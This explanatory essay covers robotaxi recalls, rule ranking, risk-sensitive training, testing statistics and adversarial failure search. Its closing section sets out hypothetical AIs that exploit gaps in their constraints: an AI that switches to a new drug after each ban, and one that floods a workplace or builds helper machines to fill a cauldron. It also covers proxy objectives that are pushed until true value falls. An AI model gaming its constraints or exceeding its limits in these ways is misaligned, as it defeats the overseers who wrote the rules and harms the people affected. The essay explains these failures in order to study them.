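The district's evidence comes from cameras on its buses. Its letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year. Only five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions the 19 in an article about incidents after the fix, which could give the impression that all of them came after it. The update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five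 may have involved cars without it. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district had counted 23 incidents by late January. That is four more in about nine weeks, compared with the average of 1.5 a week the district had reported in November. The nine weeks included the Christmas holidays, so the comparison somewhat overstates the update's effect. The update still seems to have helped in Austin, but not to have solved the problem.

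To find out more, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park in early December and tested them for four hours with seven school buses from different manufacturers. The man who lent the buses told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Testing in a car park can show whether a car recognises different kinds of bus, but it is unlikely to reveal a conflict that depends on predictions about moving traffic.

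At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

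The November repair changed which rule takes priority when the bus rule and the keep-clear rule conflict. The two rules may not have conflicted on 12 January. The car stopped correctly, and a person then told it that the bus rule didn't apply.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA wrote that it had identified a large number of incidents and that "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date". The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents. Opening it isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

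Neither statement shows how well the repair worked. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Most incidents could also have come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell, provided the later period was long enough. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Suppose there were 49 incidents in those nine weeks and 51 in the 30 school weeks afterwards. The weekly rate would have fallen from 5.4 to 1.7, although most incidents came after the fix. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

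Waymo's figure has its own weakness, because a citation requires someone to record the car and a police officer or other official to act on the recording. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. If the company published incidents per thousand encounters with a signalling school bus, before and after each release, outsiders could judge the repair directly. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so there should be enough encounters to calculate a useful rate.

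### A flooded road and a bad compromise

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, Texas (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but it only slowed the car and kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

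The recall notice doesn't explain why the software chose a lower speed. One way to get this behaviour is to turn rules into penalties and add them up, which engineers often do so that the software always has an answer even when rules conflict. Suppose a planner chooses the speed $v$, in mph, that minimises

$$J(v)=w_1(v-40)^2+w_2v^2$$

The first term penalises driving slower than the traffic, and the second penalises driving into water at speed. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each matters. The best speed is

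$$v^*=40\cdot\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}$$

If the water matters three times as much as the traffic, the car enters the flood at 10 mph. If it matters nine times as much, the car enters at 4 mph. No finite weight on the water brings the car to a stop as long as the traffic term has any weight at all. For a shallow puddle, a reduced speed is a sensible compromise. For an impassable flood, it combines the disadvantages of both rules, since the car is slow enough to obstruct traffic and still ends up in the water. (This is a toy model of how a compromise can go wrong, and Waymo's planner may work quite differently.)

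On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive as an interim remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. This shrank the operational design domain. Such a restriction can work quickly, without anyone understanding the fault first. But the car still responds to water the same way, so a flood outside the excluded conditions can produce the same result. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall notice that month.

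### Two repairs for construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks involved both conflicting rules and a failure to recognise what was ahead. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone.

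According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the May incidents may have happened because the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Rules to steer away from a hazard in the lane and not to cross a line of cones are both sensible, but the software has to choose between them when the hazard is in the open lane and the workers are behind the cones.

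Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June for a software update, which all of them had by 29 June. The update gave construction zones a higher priority, made the software better at recognising them and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to give the cars better information about planned roadworks and more remote help. It began reopening its freeway service on 25 June.

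On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. That same day, Waymo stopped selling freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

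The department noted that these incidents came after Waymo's corrective action for the ones in May. They are stronger evidence against a repair than the school-bus figures, because cars with the updated software entered the kind of zone the update was supposed to keep them out of. They don't show which part failed. If the software recognised the zone and the car still drove in, the priorities are wrong. If the software never recognised the zone, even giving construction zones the highest priority would not change the car's behaviour.

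### Ranking the rules

Waymo's repairs for school buses and construction zones each changed the priority of one rule relative to others. A more systematic approach is to rank all the rules before any conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), which came out of work on self-driving cars at nuTonomy.

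In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that takes a possible course of events and returns a number for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for no violation. The designers then say which rules have priority over which. They don't have to compare every pair. A course of events $x$ counts as at least as good as $y$ if the following holds for every rule $r$:

$$r(x)>r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some higher-priority rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

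In words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Suppose a waiting car can either stay, holding up a priority vehicle for 20 seconds, or go, passing a signalling school bus. Staying scores 0 on the bus rule and 20 on the keep-clear rule. Going scores 1 on the bus rule and 0 on the keep-clear rule. If the bus rule is more important, staying is preferred, however long the other vehicle has to wait.

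The same method would stop the car at the flood if the rule about impassable water ranked above the rule about keeping pace with traffic. The planner would first find the speeds that violate the water rule least, which leaves only a speed of 0. If the delivery robot's rules ranked keeping away from people first, staying off the road second and keeping exits clear last, it would stop in front of the fire exit, because that is the least bad choice under that ranking.

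A complete ranking of 20 rules sets the priorities within all 190 pairs and all 1,140 triples. Designers can also add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any existing preference, because the new rule only matters when the existing rules leave two options tied. But a new safety rule usually belongs near the top, where it can overturn many earlier decisions.

The main weakness of ranking rules is that the higher rule takes precedence even when a minor breach of it would prevent a much worse breach of the lower one. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) has an example from ordinary traffic. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a human driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will go around it, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Ranking the line rule higher would keep the car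 behind the truck all afternoon to avoid two seconds over the line, while ranking the obstruction rule higher would send it across the line even if the truck was about to move.

Designers can fix this by splitting a rule, for example by ranking an obstruction of more than a minute above the line and a shorter one below it. They then have 21 rules to rank instead of 20, and a threshold that may be wrong in places they haven't considered. A ranking also can't correct a wrong label, such as the "side impact" in the Cruise crash or the remote agent's "No" on 12 January.

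### Rules that a language model amends

Robots that run on vision-language models can use rules written in ordinary language, and a model can help write the exceptions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a method that generates rules from real-world data and then automatically revises them to add nuance. The resulting list is a *robot constitution*, which a model uses to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable.

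A seemingly good rule such as "never hand anyone a sharp object" would stop a robot from passing a knife to a cook who asks for one. An amended rule might allow the robot to pass a knife, handle first, to an adult who has asked for it. The aim is to find such exceptions before the robot encounters them.

To measure the results, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, drawing its undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. They compared constitutions of different lengths, from general to specific. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, which was better than with human-written constitutions or none, but still left a mismatch in roughly one case out of six. A robot needs a constitution for these hard cases, though it would presumably meet far fewer of them on routine errands, because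 the benchmark concentrates on undesirable situations.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) applied the same idea to decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works of science fiction and popular science. Generated constitutions raised agreement with human judgements from 79.4% to 95.8%, and from 23.3% to 92.3% when the prompt was designed to push the model towards bad choices. These effects are large, but the model was choosing between written answers and did not have to interpret camera images. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, came closer to a robot's actual task by adding generated videos of scenes that turn from safe to unsafe, to test whether models notice the danger and intervene.

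An automatic process can consider far more situations than a committee can, but it may not avoid the problem in Waymo's recall. Each amendment adds a clause that may conflict with the others, and their combined effect depends on how the model interprets them. With a newer model, the same constitution may lead to different actions, much as Waymo's bus rule did after the prediction method changed. The 84.3% score therefore applies only to the constitution and model tested, and engineers would have to measure it again after changing either.

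## Why rare dangers escape averages and tests

After engineers repair a rule, they need to know whether the danger has become rarer. During training, they usually look at the average cost per episode (one complete run of the task). During testing, they count failures. Both numbers can look good for a system that will eventually cause a disaster.

### Average cost and the worst one per cent

A constrained Markov decision process limits a policy's expected cost. Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone down once in every thousand deliveries on average, at a cost of 1,000, and has a cost of 0 the rest of the time. Its expected cost per delivery is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Another robot passes slightly too close to someone on every delivery, at a cost of 1 each time, so its expected cost is also 1. No limit on expected cost can rule out the first robot without also ruling out the second.

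*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) can tell them apart. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(Z)=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{0}^{\epsilon}k(u)\,du$$

Here $Z$ is the total cost of an episode, and $k(u)$ is the lowest cost that at most a fraction $u$ of episodes exceed. Among the worst 1% of the crashing robot's episodes, one in ten has a crash, with a cost of 1,000, and the rest have a cost of 0, so its CVaR is 100. The crowding robot's CVaR is 1. If the designers limit CVaR to 10, only the crowding robot meets the limit.

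A limit on the average restricts the tail a little. When costs can't be negative, CVaR is at most the expected cost divided by $\epsilon$. With an expected cost of 1, the worst 1% of episodes can average at most 100, and the crashing robot reaches that limit.

### Training with a limit on the tail

Many algorithms enforce a constraint by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost. They train the policy to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and they adjust the price by comparing the measured cost $C$ with the limit $\beta$:

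$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-\beta)\big)$$

$\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. Suppose the limit $\beta$ is 10 and the policy is the crashing robot's. If $C$ is the average cost, $C-\beta$ is −9, so the weight falls and training penalizes crashes less. If $C$ is the CVaR of the worst 1%, $C-\beta$ is 90, so the weight rises steeply.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, built a training method, SL-SAC, around this idea. One network predicts the whole range of costs that could follow an action, and the algorithm penalises actions according to the average of the highest predictions. It adjusts $\lambda$ using the actual costs of recent episodes. An earlier method, WCSAC, adjusts $\lambda$ using the network's predictions, so the price stays too low if the network underestimates the tail early in training. (The "Langevin"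 part is random noise added while training the networks that predict reward, to keep them from settling on poor estimates.)

They compared SL-SAC with five other algorithms on ten simulated tasks. In six, a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. In the other four, a simple robot had to steer clear of walls or hazards. SL-SAC's average cost was below the limit of 25 per episode on every task, and it was the lowest of the six algorithms on seven of them, counting one tie at zero. On the ant task SL-SAC also earned the highest reward. But on one of the wall tasks, a simpler algorithm earned a higher reward (about 70, compared with 47) at a lower average cost (4, compared with 19).

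Keswani and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$. Smaller values gave lower average costs with little loss of reward. With $\epsilon=1$, which is the same as using expected cost, the average cost was often near or above the limit.

These experiments provide much less evidence about rare disasters. The main runs used $\epsilon=0.5$, so CVaR averaged cost over the worst half of all episodes, and at that setting the crashing robot's CVaR is only 2. The published scores are average costs over 30 episodes for each of five training runs. A crash that happens once in 1,000 episodes has about an 86% chance of not appearing in any of those 150 episodes. In a separate driving simulator, the limit for collisions and leaving the road was an average cost of 0.1 per episode. Every method exceeded it, although SL-SAC had the lowest average cost.

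### A tail that nobody sampled

Designers could choose a much smaller $\epsilon$, but CVaR then becomes harder to estimate. Keswani and colleagues prove that the estimate's error is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\delta$ is the network's typical error across the whole range of costs. This bound is about 1.4 times $\delta$ for the worst half of episodes and 100 times $\delta$ for the worst 1 in 10,000. Calculating $\delta$ exactly requires knowing the true distribution of costs, so the researchers used the network's training loss as a rough indicator, but that loss reflects only the costs that occurred in training.

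Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode and costs 1,000, while all other episodes cost nothing. The chance that a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no disaster is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.905$$

In about 90% of batches, then, the measured CVaR is zero, whatever value of $\epsilon$ the designers choose. The true CVaR of the worst 1% is 10, but no batch gives an estimate near that. A batch with one disaster gives an estimate of 100, the average over its worst ten episodes when one has a cost of 1,000. If the limit is 5, the penalty weight $\lambda$ falls after roughly nine batches out of ten and jumps after the others. These errors would average out over many batches if the policy stayed the same, but the policy changes throughout training.

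CVaR is therefore a better measure than the average when the data contain some disasters, and no better when they contain none.

### The rule of three

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test record can show. Suppose a robot completes $n$ deliveries without a crash, and each delivery has an independent probability $p$ of a crash. The probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest crash rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

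$$(1-p)^n=0.05\ \Rightarrow\ n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\ \Rightarrow\ p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. The resulting bound, $3/n$, is called the *rule of three*. If the true crash rate were higher than $3/n$, then $n$ deliveries without a crash would occur less than 5% of the time. Engineers can therefore claim a crash rate below about 1 in 100 after 300 clean deliveries, but they need 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

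After about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*, quotes a company statement about making such events "even rarer". By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 10 million miles, and 300 million to show that it was below one per 100 million.

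The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's safety statistics are based on 170 million fully autonomous miles. A fleet that drove that far at Cruise's estimated rates would have about 2 to 17 such events on average, though Waymo's cars use different software and may have a very different rate. A record of no such events over 170 million miles would support a claim of less than one per 57 million miles. It couldn't rule out a rate of one per 100 million, because a fleet with that rate would still have an 18% chance of driving the whole distance without an event.

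The best-known calculation of this kind for self-driving cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016). They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat those rates. All the figures below are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

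| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

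A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare they are, so the required distance grows as the cars get safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and will also need other methods. Their table also shows that test driving works reasonably well for crashes, which are over a hundred times as frequent as deaths.

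In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) points out that aerospace researchers had published versions of this argument almost 25 years earlier. In the same discussion, Koopman (2025) listed reasons why such calculations may be too optimistic. Software updates and changes in where the cars drive may each invalidate the earlier miles. A fleet of 100 cars covers about 420,000 miles in a week of non-stop driving. If the company updates the software weekly and counts only miles driven on the current version, a week without an event supports only the claim that events happen at most once per 140,000 miles. Counting only those miles is probably too strict, because most updates leave most of the software's behaviour unchanged. But Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after an update that didn't change the school-bus rule, so engineers can't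 easily tell which old miles still count.

According to another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except the miles it has driven. Nobody builds one without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their software has a flaw that would cause a crash every 50 million miles. If the flaw exists, the chance of driving 100 million miles without a crash is about 13.5%. After such a run, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1.5%. If they had started at 50%, the same run would lower it only to 12%. The road test provides equally strong evidence in both cases, but the conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the earlier engineering. The message adds that strong claims remain hard to prove even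 with this method.

### Heavy tails

Engineers also fix the causes of the failures they count, so it seems that enough rounds of driving and fixing should eventually make a system safe. How well this works depends on how many different causes there are.

In a hypothetical small town, there are 10 kinds of hazard, each of which makes a robotaxi crash once per million miles. In a large city, there are 100,000 kinds, each of which causes a crash once per 10 billion miles. The total rate in both places is one crash per 100,000 miles. A robotaxi company drives 5 million miles in each place and has about 50 crashes in each. It then completely fixes every cause it has seen.

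- In the town, each kind of hazard has caused about five crashes, so the company has almost certainly seen nearly all of them. The crash rate falls by more than 99%.
- In the city, the 50 crashes almost certainly had 50 different causes. The company has removed 50 kinds out of 100,000, and the crash rate falls by 0.05%.

In statistical terms, the city's hazards have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare kinds of event make up a large share of the total risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) warns that if real-world surprises are distributed this way, a company that only drives its vehicles and fixes the failures it encounters may never reach acceptable safety.

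In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery by recording the results of a million tickets. The record probably won't include a million-dollar prize, although such prizes are the main reason people play. He explains that some rare events involve things missing from the training data, while a great many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop-sign pole is waiting to cross, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole looks similar, but the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign round. Decent training data contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both of these scenes.

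A company's incident log gives some idea of how much of its risk is still unseen. If almost every incident is of a new kind, most of the risk is probably still unseen, whereas a log of mostly repeats suggests that the company has seen most of it. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula, puts the share of future incidents that will be of an unseen kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. This gives about 100% for the city and less than 1% for the town.

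The example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of hazard, which is too pessimistic if the engineering is good. If each of the 50 fixes in the city dealt with 1,000 related kinds of hazard, with no overlap between fixes, the crash rate would fall by half. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for fixes like that, such as keeping a car still after a collision until it has located everyone nearby. In his 2018 post, Koopman also recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. He thinks a company needs to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. His forecast is mostly a matter of judgement, because no one has measured how heavy the tail is for a robotaxi in a big city.

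### Searching for failures on purpose

In a simulator, testers can choose which situations to test instead of waiting for dangerous ones to come up by chance. A program can also learn which situations are likely to cause a failure.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied two simulated systems at DeepMind. One was a car that had to drive around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall, and the other was a humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting posture. After training, a typical humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. The rule of three implies that testers need around 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the 300,000 used to train it.

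With so few falls, a program can't learn what causes them. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the humanoid was clumsier and fell much more often. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the earlier records to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition.
2. Draw a large number of starting conditions at random and score them with the network, which costs almost nothing.
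3. Run the finished system from the condition with the highest score.
4. If it doesn't fail, draw a new set and repeat.

They tested this on five trained systems of each type. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid and 1,000 for the car, while the search needed 33 and 5. The saving in time was smaller because the prediction network also had to be trained. For the humanoid, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a fall, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training.

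They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid that could still fall. A system can learn to handle the exact cases it failed on and still have the underlying weakness, and the same can happen when developers fix only the crashes in a log.

A search of this kind shows that failures exist, but it exaggerates how common they are, because it concentrates on difficult situations. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

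$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ended in failure and 0 if it didn't, $p(x_t)$ is how often the situation $x_t$ occurs in normal use, and $q(x_t)$ is how often the testers chose it. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 involves ice, but testers put ice in half of their 1,000 tests. Each failure on ice gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the robot fails 50 of the icy tests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary deliveries would probably have contained no failures.

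With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not distinguish between them. The search quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice over three times as reliable.

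The method assumes that the finished system fails in roughly the same ways as its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old weaknesses but creates a new one, the prediction network has no examples of the new one and will probably give it a low score. Testers would then rarely sample it and would usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but random tests are poor at finding rare failures.

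To calculate the weights, testers also need to know $p(x)$, the frequency of each situation in normal use. In the experiments this was easy because a program generated the tracks and postures. For real streets, testers have to estimate how often a driver brakes without warning or a pedestrian falls into the next lane. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that current driving models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates even after calibration on real data, largely because they represent extreme behaviour poorly. They propose describing the random variation in human and autonomous driving with a shifted power law, a formula with one or two parameters.

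The choice of formula can greatly change the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose a simulator uses a bell curve for how far drivers depart from their usual behaviour. A departure of more than three standard deviations happens about once in 740 times, and one of more than six about once in a billion. Under a simple power law that matches the bell curve at three standard deviations and falls by a factor of eight with each doubling, the larger departure happens about once in 5,900 times. The two models would look similar in a modest amount of everyday data, but their probabilities for the larger departure differ by a factor of around 170,000. If the simulator used the wrong formula, importance sampling would carry the error into the estimated failure rate.

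A simulator can also get the frequencies right but leave out the mechanism behind a failure. Cruise's software chose the wrong response partly because it had lost track of the woman before the impact. If a simulator gives the software the exact position of every pedestrian, the software never loses track of anyone, so even a thorough search will not find that crash.

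## How optimisation finds the gaps in a constraint

In the DeepMind experiments, a program built to search for the humanoid's failures found them far faster than random testing did. Training and planning are also searches, but for high scores rather than failures. If a harmful plan scores well and the safety constraint permits it, they can find it just as efficiently.

### From one plan in 10,000 to most deliveries

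Suppose the delivery robot's planner generates plans at random, discards those that break the half-metre rule and carries out the one with the highest score. One in 10,000 of the permitted plans is harmful, and every harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one. If the planner compares $N$ permitted plans, the chance that it picks a harmful one is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^N$$

| Permitted plans compared | Chance of picking a harmful one |
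|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A robot that picked permitted plans at random would do harm once in 10,000 deliveries. A robot that searches over 10,000 plans does harm on nearly two deliveries out of three, although the rule and the available plans are the same. An engineer who checked a random sample of permitted plans would correctly find that harmful ones are rare, but badly underestimate the danger of the robot that searches.

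The calculation depends on harmful plans having the highest scores. If harm is unrelated to the score, each of the $N$ plans is equally likely to score highest, and the chance of picking a harmful one stays at 1 in 10,000 however many plans are searched. Suppose instead that the scores of harmless and harmful plans follow bell curves of the same width, but harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average. A search over 10,000 plans then picks a harmful one about 30 times in 10,000. If harmful plans score one standard deviation lower, it picks one only about once in 750,000 searches, so searching makes the robot safer. Plans that lead to a crash can score lower in this way, because a crash delays the delivery.

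But engineers tend to write constraints against harmful plans that the planner would otherwise favour. A plan that is both dangerous and slow needs no rule, since the planner would reject it anyway. The half-metre rule exists because squeezing past people saves time, and a plan that exploits a gap in the rule probably saves time in the same way.

### What happens after a ban

Suppose the planner is choosing between three permitted plans:

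- Plan A drives at full speed through the queue at a bus stop, 0.6 m from everyone. It scores 10.
- Plan B does the same through the queue outside a bakery. It scores 9.9.
- Plan C goes round the block. It scores 6.

The company finds out about plan A and forbids the robot to drive through bus queues. The robot switches to plan B, which is just as dangerous, and loses 0.1 points. Even a very large penalty on plan A would have the same effect. The robot will choose plan C only if the company rules out both A and B. When a ban barely lowers a machine's score, the designers should check whether the machine has found another way of doing the same thing.

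*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives this problem its name. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his arguments about AI safety on the site. In the article's main example, programmers build an AI that tries to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it plans to give them cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts to research a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for it. The AI can behave well between patches because its remaining options are harmless, but the problem returns when it becomes more capable and can think of more plans.

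Arbital lists three conditions under which optimisation finds the gaps in a constraint. The machine chooses plans by their results, there are too many alternatives for anyone to describe them all, and the designers can't write down exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses has too few alternatives to meet the second condition. If a program must not play in the centre, its designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them has almost the same effect. Nobody can check every place in a city where people might queue.

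The article recommends that designers list what a machine may do instead of what it may not do. An oversight would then usually cause a delay rather than an injury, as with the cautious defaults that safety engineers choose.

In the comments, a reader named Paul objects that reasonable developers won't build a system that maximises something simple and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". The reply is that other designs will probably also search for a maximum at some point. Paul's prediction seems too optimistic for robots, because a constrained Markov decision process maximises a reward subject to written limits, which is close to the design he dismisses. But a delivery robot has far fewer options than the AI in the example, so its designers have a better chance of finding the dangerous ones.

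### Plans at the edge of what is allowed

Searches also tend to find extreme plans. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water. The score rises with the amount of water, so the machine floods the workplace. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kg, it builds other machines to carry the water. If they instead give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it can still go to extremes to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

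The delivery robot can show a milder version of this problem without unusual intelligence. If it is optimised for the shortest path past a pedestrian and must stay at least 0.5 m away, the best path often passes at exactly 0.5 m. The human drivers who recorded its demonstrations might have passed at 1.2 m. Suppose the distance sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The true distance is almost never below 0.5 m when the sensor reads 1.2 m, but it is below 0.5 m about half the time when the sensor reads 0.5 m. The sensor was accurate enough for the distance the human drivers kept, but the optimised policy passes at the distance where small errors matter most.

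A margin fixes this fault. If the robot keeps a measured distance of 0.8 m, its true distance will fall below 0.5 m in only about one pass in 740. Engineers can add a margin because they know which quantity is at its limit. It is harder to protect against an extreme they haven't thought of, and Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* suggests why people overlook such extremes. When people imagine how a machine might reach a goal, they tend to look for good, normal plans, so a strange plan with a high score may never occur to them.

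### What the objective leaves out

According to Arbital, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a machine that maximises some features of a solution tends to push any unconstrained features to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim.

In the model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective is a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value, which either reaches its maximum or gets ever closer to it.

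Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy contains only the first two. The true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0:

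| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises the whole time, so someone watching only the proxy can't see when the true value starts to fall. The last stretch adds 0.14 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 1.86.

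The general proof has three steps:

1. Choose any level of true value, $u$, and consider all the possible states of the world that are worth at least $u$. One of these states has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from that state, take a little from an attribute that the proxy omits and spend the freed resources on one that it mentions. The proxy score rises.
3. The highest possible proxy score is therefore higher than any score available at a true value of $u$ or more. A robot that pushes the proxy to its limit must end up below $u$.

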